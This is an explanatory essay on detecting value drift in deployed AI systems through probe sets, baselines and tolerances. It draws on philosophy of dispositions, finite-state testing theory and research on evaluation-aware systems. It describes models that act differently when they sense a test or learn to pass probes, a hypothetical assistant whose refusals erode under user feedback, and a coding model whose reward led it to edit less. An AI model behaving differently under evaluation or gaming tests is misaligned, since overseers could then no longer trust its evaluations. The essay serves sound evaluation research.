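# Matching answers on a fixed set of situations as a test of whether an AI system's values have changed

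## Values, probes and change after deployment

One way to test whether an AI system's values have changed is to give it the same situations at two dates and compare its answers. Each situation, with its exact wording and any surrounding text, is a *probe*. The probes together form the *probe set*, and the earlier answers form the *baseline*. If the later answers match the baseline closely enough, the tester concludes that the values have not changed. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require access to the system's inner workings, which most people interested in the question don't have.

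A *value* here is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or considerations over others, and it shows in choices across many situations. For example, someone who values discretion keeps a friend's secret at work, over dinner and when a relative asks about it directly. This definition doesn't require the system to have feelings.

A value is easy to confuse with a capability or a propensity. A *capability* is what a system can do when it tries, and it varies with the difficulty of the task. A nurse may read a simple X-ray correctly and misread a subtle one. A *propensity* is what a system tends to do, and it varies with the incentives in the situation. The same nurse may report her own mistakes on a ward that forgives them and keep quiet on a ward that sacks people for them. A tester observes propensities one situation at a time, and a value is supposed to be a more stable trait that explains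 many related propensities.

### Answers as random draws

A language model is, mechanically, a function from text to probabilities. Its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts (billions of them in a large model), fix that function. Given an input, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer $a = t_1 t_2 \dots t_n$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product:

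$$P(a \mid x) = P(t_1 \mid x)\, P(t_2 \mid x, t_1) \cdots P(t_n \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

These probabilities, taken over all possible answers to one probe, make up the *response distribution*. For questions about values, the exact wording of an answer usually matters less than its *verdict*, the choice it expresses. "I'll keep that between us" and "I won't mention it to her" are different answers with the same verdict. The probability of a verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it. An unchanged model can therefore give opposite verdicts to the same probe on different days.

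How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting, the *temperature* $T$, which divides the scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If an answer came down to a single token, "yes" or "no", and "yes" scored one point higher, the model would answer "yes" 73% of the time at temperature $T=1$, 88% of the time at $T=0.5$, and almost always as $T$ approaches zero. A fair comparison between two dates needs the same temperature at both, and testers do not always control it. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), from the technical site TecAdmin, reports that Anthropic tells users of its new flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, to leave out temperature and two related settings. That model also always reasons before it answers. The reasoning is sampled at random too, and different reasoning can lead to a different answer.

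In an invented example, an AI assistant looks after elderly clients, and one who has had a fall asks it not to tell her daughter. Testers present this situation 20 times on day 0, each time in a fresh conversation, and the assistant keeps her secret 14 times. When they repeat the test on day 180, it keeps her secret 9 times out of 20, so the share has fallen from 70% to 45%. Statistical tests can help judge whether chance alone could produce such a gap, but what the gap would mean for the assistant's values is a separate question.

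### What can change after release

The verdict on day 180 depends on the model's weights and its *context*, which is all the text it receives as input. In a typical product, the context consists of a *system prompt* that the operating company writes and places before every conversation, material from memory, and the current conversation. Any of these can change between two tests.

Weights change most often because a vendor replaces one model with another. By TecAdmin's count, in ten days of November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google released three Gemini 4 models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers use all of these through the vendors' services and cannot download them, so they can re-run an old model only for as long as the vendor keeps it available (for Fable 5.2, at least until 9 November 2027). Vendors can make a *snapshot*, a saved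 copy of weights, settings and memory state that a tester can restore, but customers mostly cannot. A customer who recorded no baseline before the vendor retired the old model can no longer make one.

Systems with the same weights can also give different answers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as "the same underlying model". Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and verified organisations can apply to use it. If asked about a software vulnerability, Fable may well refuse while Mythos helps.

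Companies also retrain models that they already run. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on narrower data, and the startup Trajectory sells an automated form of it. Customers connect an open-source model to their working applications and collect data on its performance, which the platform uses to retrain the model. Inc. Russia names the legal AI company Harvey, the finance company Rogo and Nvidia among the customers. The founders stress that a human stays in control of the training.

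Cursor, which makes a code editor, has pushed the cycle much further with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop in which Cursor releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs the result through its test suites and, if nothing has got significantly worse, releases it. One round takes about five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits that the model made, and code it never wrote could bring no penalty. Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, and its rate of editing began to fall. Cursor's engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Their account gives no sign that Composer had become worse at editing code, only less inclined to do it.

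In *continual learning*, a model keeps updating while it serves users. For the largest general-purpose models, this still seems to be at the research stage. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, and the autumn's news gives little reason to revise that. Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, which suggests that its weights do not update from daily use. Composer comes closest to being an exception, but each of its updates goes through a round of tests before release.

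On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method that gives a model a scheduled "sleep" phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model stops taking input, moves what it picked up in use into its long-term weights, and then trains on examples it generates itself. Humans still define the training rules, and Google has not announced a product that uses the method.

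Three weeks later Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors posted *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The newspaper found no independent replication, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The tests covered only maths, so they don't show how such an edit affects anything like a value.

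The system prompt is far easier to alter than the weights because an operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. Users, who see only the outputs, may never hear of the change. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to account for antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler by its Grok 3 model. Béchard (2025), in *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, reports that the company blamed unauthorized manipulations. Nobody could have told from the outputs alone whether someone had altered the weights, the prompt or some other part of the system.

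*Memory state* covers everything outside the weights that a system stores and can bring into its context, including notes, summaries and retrieved records. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024 wrote a note mainly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that compiles a memory state from past chats. A much stronger version, which began to reach users in June 2026, also revises old entries as time passes, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The memory state on day 180 can thus differ from that on day 0 in ways the user never asked for.

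ChatGPT's memory of a user can also be wrong. The Austrian newspaper Heute, in *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, gives the examples of someone who is taken for a handyman after a week of looking up repair guides, and someone who seems to live at a holiday destination after searching for places near it. Users can correct such entries, but they cannot easily tell what went into a given answer. ChatGPT may display the sources behind a personalised reply, but Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the display does not always show every factor. Deleting a chat does not delete a memory that came from it.

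Memory does not change the model's weights. Exame notes that ChatGPT has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may use a person's chats to improve its models. A conversation can therefore affect later answers soon, through memory, and perhaps much later, through the weights of a new version. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A user can also switch memory off for a single chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, and Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* explains that the user chooses at the start whether such a chat may draw on existing ones.

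The current conversation used to be the shortest-lived part of the context, a few pages of text that disappeared when the user opened a new chat. Fable 5.2 now accepts a million tokens of context. OpenAI offers always-on assistants, called dots, inside ChatGPT, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) lists Grok Bot and Meta's Muse as similar products. After days of work on one person's affairs, an agent may be answering from a context unlike any its developer tried before release.

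### Why evaluations expire

Developers have usually trained a model, frozen its weights, evaluated the frozen model and released that same model. The evaluation depends on the freezing. When a government safety institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, its report describes the model people will use only because the tested and released models are identical. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that they stop being identical if the model learns during deployment. The evaluation then becomes less reliable over time.

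The Initiative describes CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights from user feedback. CodeBot refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals, saying that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, each such exchange makes CodeBot slightly less likely to refuse, and after thousands of them the evaluators' finding no longer holds. This can happen without an attack or a decision to loosen the system. Safety training gives no special protection, because its effects are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Composer's shift towards asking clarifying questions is a real but milder case of the same mechanism, in which an oversight in the reward changed a deployed model's behaviour.

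*Value drift* is change in a system's values after deployment that nobody decided on. The Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* entry uses the term more loosely, applying it to people as well as AI systems and to changes that are only "often" unintended. Deliberately retraining an assistant to be stricter about confidentiality changes its values but is not drift. CodeBot's sliding threshold would be drift if it reflected a changed disposition and not just a changed habit in one kind of exchange.

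Developers, auditors and users have different reasons to care whether a system's values change after deployment. A developer wants to know that an update meant to improve coding made no unintended changes, which ordinary test suites may miss because they look mainly for lost performance. An auditor who certified one version needs to know whether the certificate still applies. If harm follows, someone will have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both caused it. The client who confided in her assistant on day 0 is still relying on it on day 180, probably without notice that it has changed.

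Memory, system prompts and long conversations all change a model's response distribution even when its weights are fixed, so an evaluation run with an empty memory may describe a heavily used assistant badly. The Initiative therefore goes too far when it says that evaluations of a frozen model stay valid until the next update.

The Initiative suggests a *drift bound* as one possible remedy. A deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested, and a larger departure would trigger a new evaluation. The Initiative concedes that no one has fully developed the idea. A probe set with a recorded baseline is an obvious way to measure this distance, provided that someone can define exactly when answers count as the same. If a system learns from use, frequent testing can add the probes to its training data, and the model may learn to pass them. A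 tester can avoid this by running the probes on a restored snapshot and keeping the answers out of the training data.

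## What it means to call values unchanged because answers match

A drift bound works only if the tester has settled beforehand what counts as the same answer. The definition has five ingredients: a probe set $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a baseline system $A$, a later system $B$, a distance $d$ between response distributions, and a *tolerance* $\varepsilon$, the largest distance that still counts as the same. Write $A(x)$ for the response distribution of $A$ on probe $x$. Then $A$ and $B$ are *behaviourally equivalent* on the probe set if

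$$d\big(A(x_i),\, B(x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every probe } x_i$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ the distributions must match exactly. The condition must hold for every probe because an average can hide a large change on one of them. If an assistant completely reverses its answer on one probe in a hundred and stays exactly as it was on the rest, its average distance is one percentage point, which would pass almost any tolerance, but the reversed probe might be the one about sedating a client without her consent.

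A simple choice for $d$ is the total variation distance. It adds up the differences in probability over all the verdicts $v$ and halves the sum:

$$d(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v \lvert P(v) - Q(v) \rvert$$

With only two verdicts, this distance is the difference in the probability of either one. If the shares in the example of the client's secret were the true probabilities, the assistant moved 25 points, from 70% to 45%. The result also depends on how the tester sorts answers into verdicts. Suppose that on day 0 the assistant keeps the secret 70% of the time, tells the daughter 20% and declines to promise either way 10%, and that on day 180 the figures are 70%, 5% and 25%. A tester who records only "kept" and "not kept" measures a distance of zero, while one who records all three verdicts measures 15 points.

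The tester also has to say what $A$ and $B$ are. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, point out that "the model" may mean the bare model, the model with its system prompt and filters, or a whole product with search tools attached, and that each behaves differently. They compare the bare model to a fragile glass and the surrounding software to a protective box. The glass stays fragile inside the box, but dropping the box tests the two together. So if a company rewrites only the system prompt between day 0 and day 180, the bare model is the same, but the product may well fail the test. Both findings would be correct, so a report is useful only if it specifies which system was tested.

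### Four grades of sameness

"The same answers" can mean four different things. In the strictest sense, both systems always produce the same text. A looser requirement is that they always reach the same verdict, in whatever words. Looser again is that each verdict has the same probability under both systems, although any two particular answers may disagree. Loosest of all, the probabilities may differ by up to the tolerance. Each grade implies all the looser ones. The client's request for secrecy shows that none of them implies a stricter one (the tolerance here is 5 points):

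| Day 0 | Day 180 | Strictest grade that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Always "I'll keep that between us" | Always "I'll keep that between us" | Same text |
| Always "I'll keep that between us" | Always "I won't mention it to her" | Same verdict |
| Keeps the secret 70% of the time | Keeps the secret 70% of the time | Same verdict probabilities |
| Keeps the secret 70% of the time | Keeps the secret 67% of the time | Same within tolerance |
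| Keeps the secret 70% of the time | Keeps the secret 45% of the time | None |

The two strictest grades are of little use for a system whose answers vary randomly, because it fails them even when compared with itself. If the assistant keeps the secret 70% of the time, two of its own answers agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Real models vary like this even at low temperatures. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict emojis, a task that involves considerable subjective judgement. More than half of the questions got inconsistent answers over five runs at a temperature of 0.2.

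Comparing the probabilities of each system's answers is a better test than comparing only the answer each gives most often. If only the most common answers were compared, an assistant whose rate of keeping the secret fell from 95% to 55% would count as unchanged, and one whose rate fell from 51% to 49% would count as changed.

Reducing answers to verdicts leaves out the reasons behind them. The assistant might keep the secret because the client has a right to decide who knows about her health, or because the daughter might cancel the subscription if she heard of the fall. A system's values depend partly on which of these considerations it favours. A tester can count the stated reason as part of the verdict, but then someone has to classify the reasons, and a stated reason may not be the one that produced the choice.

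### If values are dispositions

If the answers match at the grade the tester chose, whether the values also match depends on what values are. On the *constitutive* reading, having the same values is nothing more than behaving alike in the relevant situations. On the *evidential* reading, values are something in the system that helps produce its behaviour, and similar behaviour is a sign of similar values, much as a normal temperature is a sign of health.

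The best case for the constitutive reading starts from the idea of a disposition. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it *would* break if someone did. Voudouris and colleagues argue that the capabilities and propensities of AI systems are properties of this kind. They write a disposition as a function

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where $v$ is a behaviour, $\pi$ stands for the features of the situation and $\theta$ for the features of the system. To measure it, a tester holds the system fixed, varies the situation and records how the probability of the behaviour changes.

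They then divide the features of the situation into *task demands*, which make a behaviour harder or easier to carry out, and *incentives*, which make a system more or less inclined to attempt it. To measure a capability such as arithmetic, the tester might vary the number of steps and the length of the numbers. To measure a propensity such as the tendency to give forbidden advice, the tester might vary how urgently the user seems to need it, how the user justifies the request and whether anyone appears to be watching. Both kinds of test produce a curve, whose shape would be lost in a single score.

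The division between capability and propensity is useful in the case of the fall. Suppose the probe includes a long medical note, and one line deep in it says that the client takes blood thinners, which make a blow to the head far more dangerous. On day 0 the assistant misses the line and keeps the secret. By day 180 it has become a better reader, and it tells the daughter. The verdict has changed, but perhaps only because the assistant's capability has. The tester can check by stating the danger in the first sentence, which makes the task less demanding. If both versions then tell the daughter equally often, the difference lay in reading. To look for a change in propensity, the tester keeps the facts plain and varies the incentives, for example by adding that the daughter pays for the service. Two versions might both keep the secret 70% of the time without that detail, but 65% and 20% of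 the time with it.

If a value is a disposition in this sense, two systems with the same curves in all relevant situations have the same values. The tester doesn't have to understand the weights, because, as Voudouris and colleagues say, one can measure a disposition without knowing the mechanism behind it. They don't define "values", though, and mention the word only as one of several that people use too loosely.

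In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that for a person to value something is just to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern. One of his examples is a 19-year-old neighbour who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said that he couldn't afford a four-year university. If he generally lived that way, he valued the truck over the education, whatever he might have said if asked. On this account, the machinery behind the pattern matters only because it produces the pattern. Space aliens with a completely different kind of mind would have desires if they fitted the pattern closely enough. This makes the account easy to apply to AI systems, since nobody has to find anything like a human brain in them first.

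However, the pattern Schwitzgebel has in mind includes much more than outward behaviour. A father who wants his daughter to do well at school will encourage her, but he will also feel disappointed when she fails and plan with her schooling in mind. The account gives feelings and thoughts the same weight as actions, and so avoids the problems of older theories that defined the mind by behaviour alone. A probe set of verdicts covers only the actions. A tester may see some of a model's reasoning, but whether the model feels anything is an open question that no list of verdicts can settle. So even the philosophical theory most favourable to the constitutive reading doesn't quite support it in the form a tester needs.

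David Lewis's theory is often the first that comes to mind here. Roughly, Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This helps less than the title suggests, because it explains which things are values, such as friendship or knowledge, and not what it takes for a particular agent to hold a value. Smith (1989), who wrote for the same symposium, describes Lewis's aim as saying what it is for something to be a value "quite generally", and Lewis treats the nature of the attitude of valuing as a separate question. His theory is still a respectable precedent for explaining value through psychology and dispositions alone.

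If, as Lewis holds, only dispositions under ideal conditions count, then some situations are poor guides to what an agent values. We don't judge people's values by what they say under threat or when exhausted. If a test includes a user who bullies the assistant for an hour, the tester has to decide whether giving in shows a weak commitment to discretion or only the effect of bullying.

Voudouris and colleagues insist that a disposition is more than a statistical regularity in a set of test results, and concerns what a system would do across a whole range of situations. This matters even on the constitutive reading, which holds that values just are dispositions. A fixed test samples a narrow part of the range, so anyone who accepts that reading must still infer from the test answers how the system would behave in the rest. There are also theorems about how little a finite number of tests can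 settle.

### If behaviour is only evidence

The evidential reading draws on a long argument against behaviourism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes analytical behaviourism as a theory about what mental words mean. On this theory, saying that someone has a belief describes what the person might do in various situations, rather than reporting an inner state. The view is most closely associated with Gilbert Ryle, a British philosopher of the mid-twentieth century.

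One objection is that a tendency to behave a certain way can't cause itself. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, imagines a man called Brad who behaves jealously at the slightest provocation. We would ordinarily guess that he does so because he is jealous, although he might instead be rehearsing for a part in a Jacobean tragedy. But if his jealousy just is his tendency to behave that way, it can't cause that tendency, so the ordinary explanation is empty.

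The same problem arises for the assistant that keeps its client's secret, and there it has practical consequences. The assistant may keep the secret because it favours discretion, or because it tends to go along with whomever it is talking to. Both causes would produce the same answers to every probe in which the client is the one asking. But if the daughter asked directly, the discreet assistant would keep quiet and the agreeable one would tell her. So a tester who cares only about future behaviour still has a reason to care about causes, because they help predict what the assistant will do outside the test.

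A dispositionalist can reply that a disposition has a cause too. A glass breaks partly because of what it is made of, and Voudouris and colleagues require that features of the system and features of the situation jointly cause the behaviour. This answers Braddon-Mitchell's objection that nothing is left to cause the behaviour, but it also concedes something to the evidential side. Two glasses may be equally fragile for different reasons. Similarly, an update could replace whatever produces the assistant's answers without changing the answers. Whether the value has changed then depends on whether we identify it with the disposition or with its basis.

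Hilary Putnam attacked from another direction. He imagined warriors, whom he called super-spartans, who feel pain as we do and have trained themselves never to show it. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, lists this among the main objections, along with the difficulty of analysing one mental state without mentioning others. If the warriors are possible, then pain and the tendency to show pain can come apart, and perhaps valuing and choosing can too. The usual reply is that dispositions hold only when nothing interferes. Schwitzgebel wants his daughter to do her homework, but he won't press her to do it if the house is on fire, and the warriors' training is an interference of the same sort. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it

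 leaves the tester having to know which conditions are normal, and an AI system under test may not be in them.

There is also a positive argument that something lies behind the behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue, mainly about belief, that minds store representations and that this explains psychological findings that a purely dispositional account doesn't. The counterpart in a language model would be some structure in the weights that represents keeping confidences. On the evidential reading, a developer who can look inside the model has good reason to look for that structure.

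The two readings disagree only about systems that would behave alike in every possible situation, tested or not. On the evidential reading, the values of two such systems could still differ. The constitutive reading denies this, but loses little by doing so, because the difference could never harm the people who have to live with the systems. The harm comes from behaviour in situations that nobody tested, and there, on both readings, matching answers should be treated as evidence and the strength of that evidence assessed.

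### Values spread over contexts

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model's values are better described by a distribution than by a point. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and posed each question in 625 contexts. The contexts combined four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. The researchers converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as power, benevolence and tradition, which gave each model a distribution of scores with a centre and a spread.

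To compare two clouds, they treat both as normal distributions and use the 2-Wasserstein distance. For a single value, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it reduces to

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2 + (\sigma_A - \sigma_B)^2$$

Suppose an assistant's score for discretion averages 0.6 on both dates, but its standard deviation across contexts grows from 0.05 to 0.25. Comparing the averages shows no change, but $W_2$ is 0.2. The later assistant is as discreet on average, but its discretion depends much more on context, which a client would want to know.

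The proposal also redefines drift as a change in the cloud. By this definition, a model that answers differently under social pressure hasn't changed its values, because its response to pressure is already part of the cloud.

A cloud of scores doesn't show which context produced which score. Suppose the assistant keeps quiet about minor falls 90% of the time and about serious ones 30% of the time, and after an update the two figures swap. The centre and spread are the same, so the distance between the clouds is zero, even though the assistant now hides most of the dangerous falls. Zhang and colleagues used this distance to compare models with human populations, and they couldn't pair the scores because the people had not answered in the same 625 contexts. A tester with a baseline can pair them, and should compare probe by probe.

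Zhang and colleagues lean towards the evidential reading. They define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure", a core distinct from the answers that express it. Their evidence for this core is weaker than their evidence that a model's answers cluster. Many of the clusters are tight, with 11 of 21 representative models varying less than any national population in the survey, but a dispositionalist can accept that and call the tight cluster the value. Another argument for the core rests on the emoji task, where the models repeated wrong answers far more often than they gave right ones, but a persistent error about emojis is hardly a sign of a value.

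### Small changes that add up

If $A$ exactly matches $B$ and $B$ exactly matches $C$, then $A$ exactly matches $C$, but this can fail when answers only have to match within a tolerance. Suppose a company updates the assistant 20 times, and each update lowers its rate of keeping the secret by 2 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, every update passes when the tester compares it with the previous version, even though the rate falls from 70% to 30% over the 20 updates. At the pace of Cursor's Composer, 20 updates would take a little over four days.

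The distance between the first version and the last can be as large as the sum of the steps:

$$d(A_0, A_k) \le d(A_0, A_1) + d(A_1, A_2) + \dots + d(A_{k-1}, A_k)$$

Twenty updates of up to 5 points each can move the rate by as much as 100 points, a complete reversal. Even if each update moved the rate 2 points up or down at random, after 20 updates it would typically be about $2\sqrt{20} \approx 9$ points from where it started, still well outside the tolerance.

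This is a problem for the constitutive reading. If having the same values is nothing more than being within 5 points, then each version of the assistant has the same values as the next, yet the first and last have different ones, which conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "the same". A defender can require an exact match, which hardly any updated system will achieve, or accept that sharing values is a matter of degree. Schwitzgebel's account already allows for degrees, since people fit the pattern of a desire more or less closely, and some neither clearly have the desire nor clearly lack it. The evidential reading avoids the paradox because it treats matching answers only as evidence of unchanged values, and that evidence gets weaker with each step.

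The obvious fix is to compare every version with the original baseline. The assistant then passes after the first update (2 points from the original) and the second (4 points), and fails after the third (6 points). Every version that passes is within 5 points of the original. Two passing versions can still differ from each other by up to 10 points if one has moved up and the other down, but never by more, however many updates there are.

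The repair has drawbacks. The tester must keep the baseline as long as the comparisons continue. If the baseline consists of 20 recorded answers, chance variation in them affects every later comparison. If the tester thinks of a better probe on day 90, that probe has no baseline answer unless someone can still run the original system.

A fixed baseline also treats deliberate improvements as failures. If the company decides that the assistant should always report a serious head injury, the new version will keep failing the old test until the company records a new baseline, which resets the measured change to zero. A company that replaced its baseline whenever the assistant came close to the limit would soon be back to comparing each version with the last, and eight replacements at 5 points each would allow the same 40-point slide. To guard against this, it can change the baseline only on probes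 that the decision was meant to affect and keep the original answers for all the others. Comparing with the previous version is still useful, because when a system fails against the original, the step-by-step record helps to find the updates responsible.

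## Why matching answers on some situations leave others open

An assistant that matches its original baseline has matched it only on the probes. The case for doubting that it would also match elsewhere is short enough to set out premise by premise:

1. A tester can put only a finite number of probes to a system.
2. In use, the system meets situations that are not among the probes.
3. A system's behaviour in one situation does not logically fix its behaviour in another.

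For any set of recorded answers, there is a possible system that would give exactly those answers and behave differently in some other situation. People can accept this and still disagree about how much it matters, because many things are possible but too unlikely to worry about. Someone who trusts the test will say that real AI systems have some structure that ties their answers together, so that one answer is a good guide to the next. How much this structure helps depends on what it is and how much the tester knows about it.

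### Moore's sealed machines

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proved this point for *finite-state machines*, a simple kind of machine with a fixed number of internal states. When the machine receives an input, a fixed rule determines its output and its next state. For example, a drinks machine that charges two coins moves from "nothing paid" to "one coin paid" after the first coin, then releases a drink and moves back after the second.

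Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that Moore was mainly interested in reverse engineering, where an engineer tries to work out what is inside a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. Moore proved that no finite experiment can settle this, because for any such experiment, other machines would have produced the same results. Some further experiment would tell them apart from the original.

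Suppose an engineer never puts more than 200 coins into a drinks machine in one run. A second machine could match the first exactly for 200 coins, then keep the 201st without giving anything for it. It would need many more states to keep count, but the engineer's records would not reveal them. Testing a hundred identical copies would not help, because no run would reach the 201st coin. Longer runs would not rule out a machine that counts higher.

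Fields concludes that observation can establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum. He also restates the theorem to say that no finite record of observations can prove that they all came from the same system, which applies directly to testing a system at two dates. He gives the example of an observer whose only instrument is a simple Geiger counter. A cobalt source one metre away and a caesium source four times as strong, two metres away, both typically give a reading of 3, so someone could swap them without changing the observer's records. The sources would still behave differently if the observer stepped back a metre, which would cut the radiation from the cobalt to a quarter but from the caesium only to four ninths.

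Unlike Moore's machines, a language model samples its answers at random, and its weights don't change from one message to the next, so the text in its context serves as its state. Testers still face the same problem, because an assistant could have the right response distribution on every probe of up to 200 messages and a different one after that. Fields adds that people can still build a model of a system, rely on it and test it further. The theorem undermines only the assumption that the model is complete.

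### When a finite test is enough

Moore's second machine worked as a counterexample only because it could have as many extra states as it needed. A machine with at most, say, ten states can't count to 200, and an engineer who knows that limit can use a finite test to determine how the sealed machine responds to every input sequence. M. P. Vasilevskii published bounds on the length of such a test in 1973, and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a practical method for constructing one.

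Chow's tester has a complete design with $n$ states and wants to know whether it is equivalent to the correct version, which the tester knows only through a specification and which has at most $m$ states. The recipe needs a set $P$ of input sequences that together take the design through every one of its transitions, and a set $W$ of sequences that can tell any two of its states apart. If $X$ is the set of possible inputs, the test consists of every sequence in $P$ followed by every sequence in

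$$Z = W \,\cup\, X W \,\cup\, X^2 W \,\cup\, \dots \,\cup\, X^{m-n} W$$

where $X^2 W$, for example, means any two inputs followed by a sequence from $W$. Chow proved that if the two machines respond alike to all of these, they respond alike to every possible input sequence, however long. He assumes that both machines accept the same inputs and that the tester's estimate of $m$ is not too low.

The sequences in $W$ are needed because a machine can give the right output but move to the wrong state, and this error may not show immediately. Chow points out that a test that only goes through each transition once will catch every wrong output but can miss a move to the wrong state. Similarly, an AI assistant could give a client a discreet reply, then write her secret into a memory file that it later uses when talking to her daughter. A set of single questions, each in a fresh conversation, can't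 detect this.

Chow tried the method by hand on real designs. One module of a process control system, with 5 states and 4 inputs, needed 48 sequences with an average length of three, and they exposed a subtle error that simpler methods could have missed. A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs needed about 400 sequences. In both cases he assumed that the correct version had no extra states. Each extra state the tester allows for makes the longest sequences one input longer, so with 4 inputs there are four times as many of them. Allowing for ten extra states in the process control module would multiply the number by about a million. Chow therefore calls it crucial to keep the numbers of states and inputs small.

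Language models do have a bounded number of states, but the bound is useless. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts a million tokens of context, it can receive at most about

$$(10^5)^{10^6} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$$

different full-length contexts. That is a finite number, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice, a bound this large gives the tester nothing to work with. Chow's recipe would also require a complete table of states for the earlier system, and a baseline of recorded answers is nothing like that.

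Chow handles large machines by treating a group of related inputs as one abstract input. A tester might likewise treat every request for secrecy as the same situation and need only a few hundred probes. This works if the assistant responds to all those requests in the same way. But if it treats requests about money differently from those about health, or requests in Polish differently from those in English, the grouping hides the difference the tester is looking for.

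### The argument for systems that may notice a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, restates the problem for AI systems in terms of probabilities. He asks whether tests can verify that a system is *aligned*, meaning roughly that it follows the goals and norms its developers intended, and when behaviour is enough to identify the property behind it.

An *interaction history* is a finite exchange of inputs and responses, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all of them. A test, or *evaluation regime* $E$, can produce only a finite subset $\mathcal{H}_E$. A *hypothesis* $\theta$ about the system specifies how it would behave in every history through a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of response $a$ given the history $h$ and a signal $z$. The signal is anything available to the system that is correlated with being tested, such as the formatting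 of the prompt. Santos-Grueiro calls a system *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a signal, even if the dependence is only a habit and the system doesn't understand what a test is.

Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under $E$ if they give the same probability to every set of data that the test could produce. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it in this sense. In the vocabulary of probes, this is behavioural equivalence with a tolerance of zero, and it presupposes a tester who knows every response distribution exactly. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

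- The tester observes behaviour only in the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which the system's behaviour depends on the signal $z$.
- At least two different hypotheses agree everywhere in $\mathcal{H}_E$ and disagree outside it.

It follows that no test with regime $E$ can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof writes out the probability of observing a history $h_t$, in which the tester's inputs are $o_1, \dots, o_t$ and the system's responses are $a_1, \dots, a_t$:

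$$P_\theta(h_t) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(o_j \mid h_{j-1})\Big) \int \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{t} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_{j-1}, o_j, z)\Big)\, P(z \mid E)\, dz$$

Here $h_{j-1}$ is the exchange before step $j$. The chance of each input, which stands outside the integral, and the chance of each signal, $P(z \mid E)$, depend on the test and not on which hypothesis is true. The hypotheses differ only in $\pi_\theta$, and by assumption it takes the same values under both throughout the test. So every history has the same probability under both, and a tester who tried to guess which was true would do no better than chance. Repeating the same probes many times would not help.

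The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, because a test can't separate two hypotheses that agree on everything it can show. The proof doesn't really use the assumption about signals. That assumption matters when a tester tries to shrink the untested area by making the probes more like real use. If the system can respond to some remaining difference between the probes and real use, it may behave differently even in situations that look to the tester like ones already covered.

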